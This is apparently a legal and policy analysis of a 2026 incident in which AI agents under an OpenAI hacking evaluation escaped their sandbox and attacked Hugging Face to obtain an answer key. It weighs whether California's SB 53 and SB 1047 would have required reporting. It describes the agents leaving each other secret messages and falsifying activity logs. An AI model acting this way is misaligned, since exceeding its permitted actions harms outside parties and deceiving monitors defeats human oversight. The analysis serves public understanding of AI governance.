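The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). Agents had also left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Nobody was physically hurt, and the known financial damage was small.

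The Hugging Face incident provides direct evidence, which the biology trials could not, that leading models could attack a real company without anyone asking them to. It is weaker evidence that they could have caused $500 million in damage, because they were trying to get an answer key and the company shut them out.

### Was the incident reportable under SB 53?

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws whose reporting rules were clearly in force that July. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which must involve actual deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

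Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each part of the fourth definition and found it uncertain whether any of them applied. They couldn't tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because no public report said whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the investigators reported that agents had falsified their logs. This largely answered the question, since falsifying logs deceives whoever monitors the agent.

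SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this part of the definition. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

They expected the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet. The incident caused little damage and no injuries, far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar loss in the statute, and most improvements in a model's capability raise its potential for harm somewhat. But the law lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these agents did both. Snow's answer is defensible, but he gave it before the investigators published their findings, and the case for requiring a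 report has become stronger since.

Arnold and Llerena also objected more generally that officials need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or how much danger it posed, but SB 53 requires developers to report only if both are already established. Even then, the state's reporting form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

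The incident could still have consequences under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, Mission Local reports. The law requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, Bonta could seek up to $1 million per violation, whether or not the company had to report the break-in. OpenAI spent about $1 million an hour on research and training compute in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's budget.

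### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because an event could qualify under the bill in several ways. The final text supports the view that the incident would have had to be reported, with some doubt about one phrase. It gives less support to the idea that the bill would have prevented or punished the break-in.

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for either of the two models it described, so it is not certain that the bill would have covered them. GPT-5 was probably below the bill's compute threshold, but by July 2026 OpenAI had pre-trained at least one new model from scratch and was spending billions of dollars a year on compute. The bill would very likely have covered the unreleased model, and it needed to cover only one of the two to apply.

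The bill would normally still have covered the model with reduced safeguards, because it also covered modified copies and copies combined with other software. But if OpenAI had removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning a copy for less than $10 million, the bill would not have covered that copy, because of the drafting error in the definition of a derivative.

Of the four kinds of safety incident that the California Legislature listed, the break-in fits two well.

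| Kind of incident | Does the July incident fit? |
|---|---|
| A model acts on its own in a way no user requested | Yes. OpenAI asked for hacking inside the test only |
| Someone steals or releases the weights, or they escape | Probably not. Public accounts describe agents that got out, not weights |
| Technical or administrative controls fail critically | Yes. The models reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it |
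| Someone uses the model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm | No. There was no critical harm |

OpenAI could have disputed that the break-in met the requirement that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. It could have argued that the break-in revealed a risk without increasing it, because the models were just as capable the week before. It could have added that agents looking for test answers were never likely to cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

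The state would have replied that agents trained to hack are more dangerous on the open internet than in a sealed test, so the risk rose when they got out, even if Hugging Face soon brought it back down. The bill did not require a large increase, whereas SB 53 requires a "materially" increased risk. SB 1047 also required a report once a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so OpenAI could not have waited for proof. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

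SB 53 is better worded on this point. It requires an incident to "demonstrate" increased risk, so an event that only reveals a danger can count. The original RAISE Act's definition was better still. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and gave unrequested autonomous behavior and failed controls as examples. New York replaced that definition with California's in March 2026, less than four months before the break-in.

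A report to the attorney general might not have arrived much before the public announcement. According to a forum post, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 and OpenAI "supposedly" learned of it on July 18 or 19, when the FBI called. If that is right, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 21 or 22. OpenAI made its announcement on July 21. But Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If those signs were enough for a reasonable belief, the deadline would have passed weeks earlier.

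### Duties during a test

SB 1047's strictest rules would mostly not have applied to the test. The bill exempted uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of a model from its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk, and from the duties to assess a model and put safeguards in place before use. This was sensible, because a developer has to be able to run a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it is.

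The attorney general could have argued that a hacking test in an environment the models could escape from was not a "reasonable" evaluation, a word the bill did not define. A court might have accepted that argument if OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, but would have been more reluctant if the models had found a weakness no competent engineer would have foreseen.

The duties that began before training had no exception for testing. One required developers to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" to stop the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A secure test environment seems like an obvious example. OpenAI could have replied that the bill listed these duties as things to do before training, and that the company had done them. In any case, the duty covered only critical harms, so the state would have had to show that poor containment created an unreasonable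 risk of one.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have done little good in this incident until OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and Hugging Face found out before OpenAI did. A shutdown requirement is useful only if the developer also monitors its models well.

The audits required by SB 1047 might have made more difference. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and Mission Local reports that their access covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had the right to see any unredacted material the audit required and a duty to assess the company's internal controls. But the bill called for one audit a year starting in 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July.

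### Possible penalties

An incident was not in itself a violation of SB 1047. To fine OpenAI, the attorney general would have had to prove a violation that did harm or posed an imminent risk. A late report would have been a violation, but it probably would not have led to a fine, because the break-in was already over. The state could still have asked a court to order the company to report on time in future.

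Failing to take reasonable care over containment could have cost more. The agents broke in to get the answers to their test, and if they took any, a court might have treated that as "theft or misappropriation of property", which would have been grounds for a fine. For a model the size of Grok 4, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $69 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The attorney general could also have sought damages, though the known losses were small.

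All of this assumes that OpenAI would have run the same test the same way if SB 1047 had been law. It might have been more careful, knowing that the state could sue and that an auditor would read its records. Such a law is meant to encourage that care, but nobody can say how large the effect would have been.

### What the two sides made of it

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that his work on AI wasn't finished. By September he was more combative, telling Mission Local that critics had called his warnings science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong."

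He was right that the bill's concern with autonomous models was not science fiction. A model escaping a test and attacking a stranger was still hypothetical in 2024, but it has since happened. The incident caused no critical harm, however, so it does not show that catastrophe was as close as some of the bill's supporters believed. It also provides little evidence about biological weapons, which had been the most discussed danger.

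Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, made a more careful argument to Mission Local: with SB 1047 in place, the state could have started work on mandatory audits and on requiring companies to prevent this sort of loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake.

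Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislature would have to change the definition of a reportable incident, which did not trigger a report in July.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level and called for an AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. A national regulator would be better placed to investigate an attack that crosses state lines, but the bill's opponents also preferred federal regulation in 2024, and two years later there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI. Lofgren and Khanna could have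 made a stronger case by pointing out that the bill exempted reasonable evaluations from its main prohibition, so it might not have stopped the evaluation that led to the incident.

### State and federal action in 2026

More incidents came to light after July. AI systems from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those events either, according to Mission Local. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company but got little.

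Arnold and Llerena suggested requiring developers to report any event that would change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Such events would include surprising behavior, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even if nobody had been hurt. They also wanted regulators to be able to investigate and to see more of what companies do with unreleased models. SB 53's internal-use summaries provide some of this information, but a developer has to send one only if it has made an assessment, so it can avoid the duty by assessing less.

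California also returned to auditing with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Newsom issued an order on September 18.

The federal government had meanwhile been trying to limit such state laws. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review reports. Illinois also went ahead with its law seven months later. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let developers meet state incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, if the state has approved one.

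Wiener spent much of 2026 running for the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi is giving up. On September 3 he and other lawmakers, including Bores, called for frontier companies to slow down, though he did not support a complete pause. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave his campaign hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026) reported that Wiener won in the November midterms and that Chan conceded. When he enters Congress in January 2027, he can work on the federal law that opponents of SB 1047 said they wanted instead.
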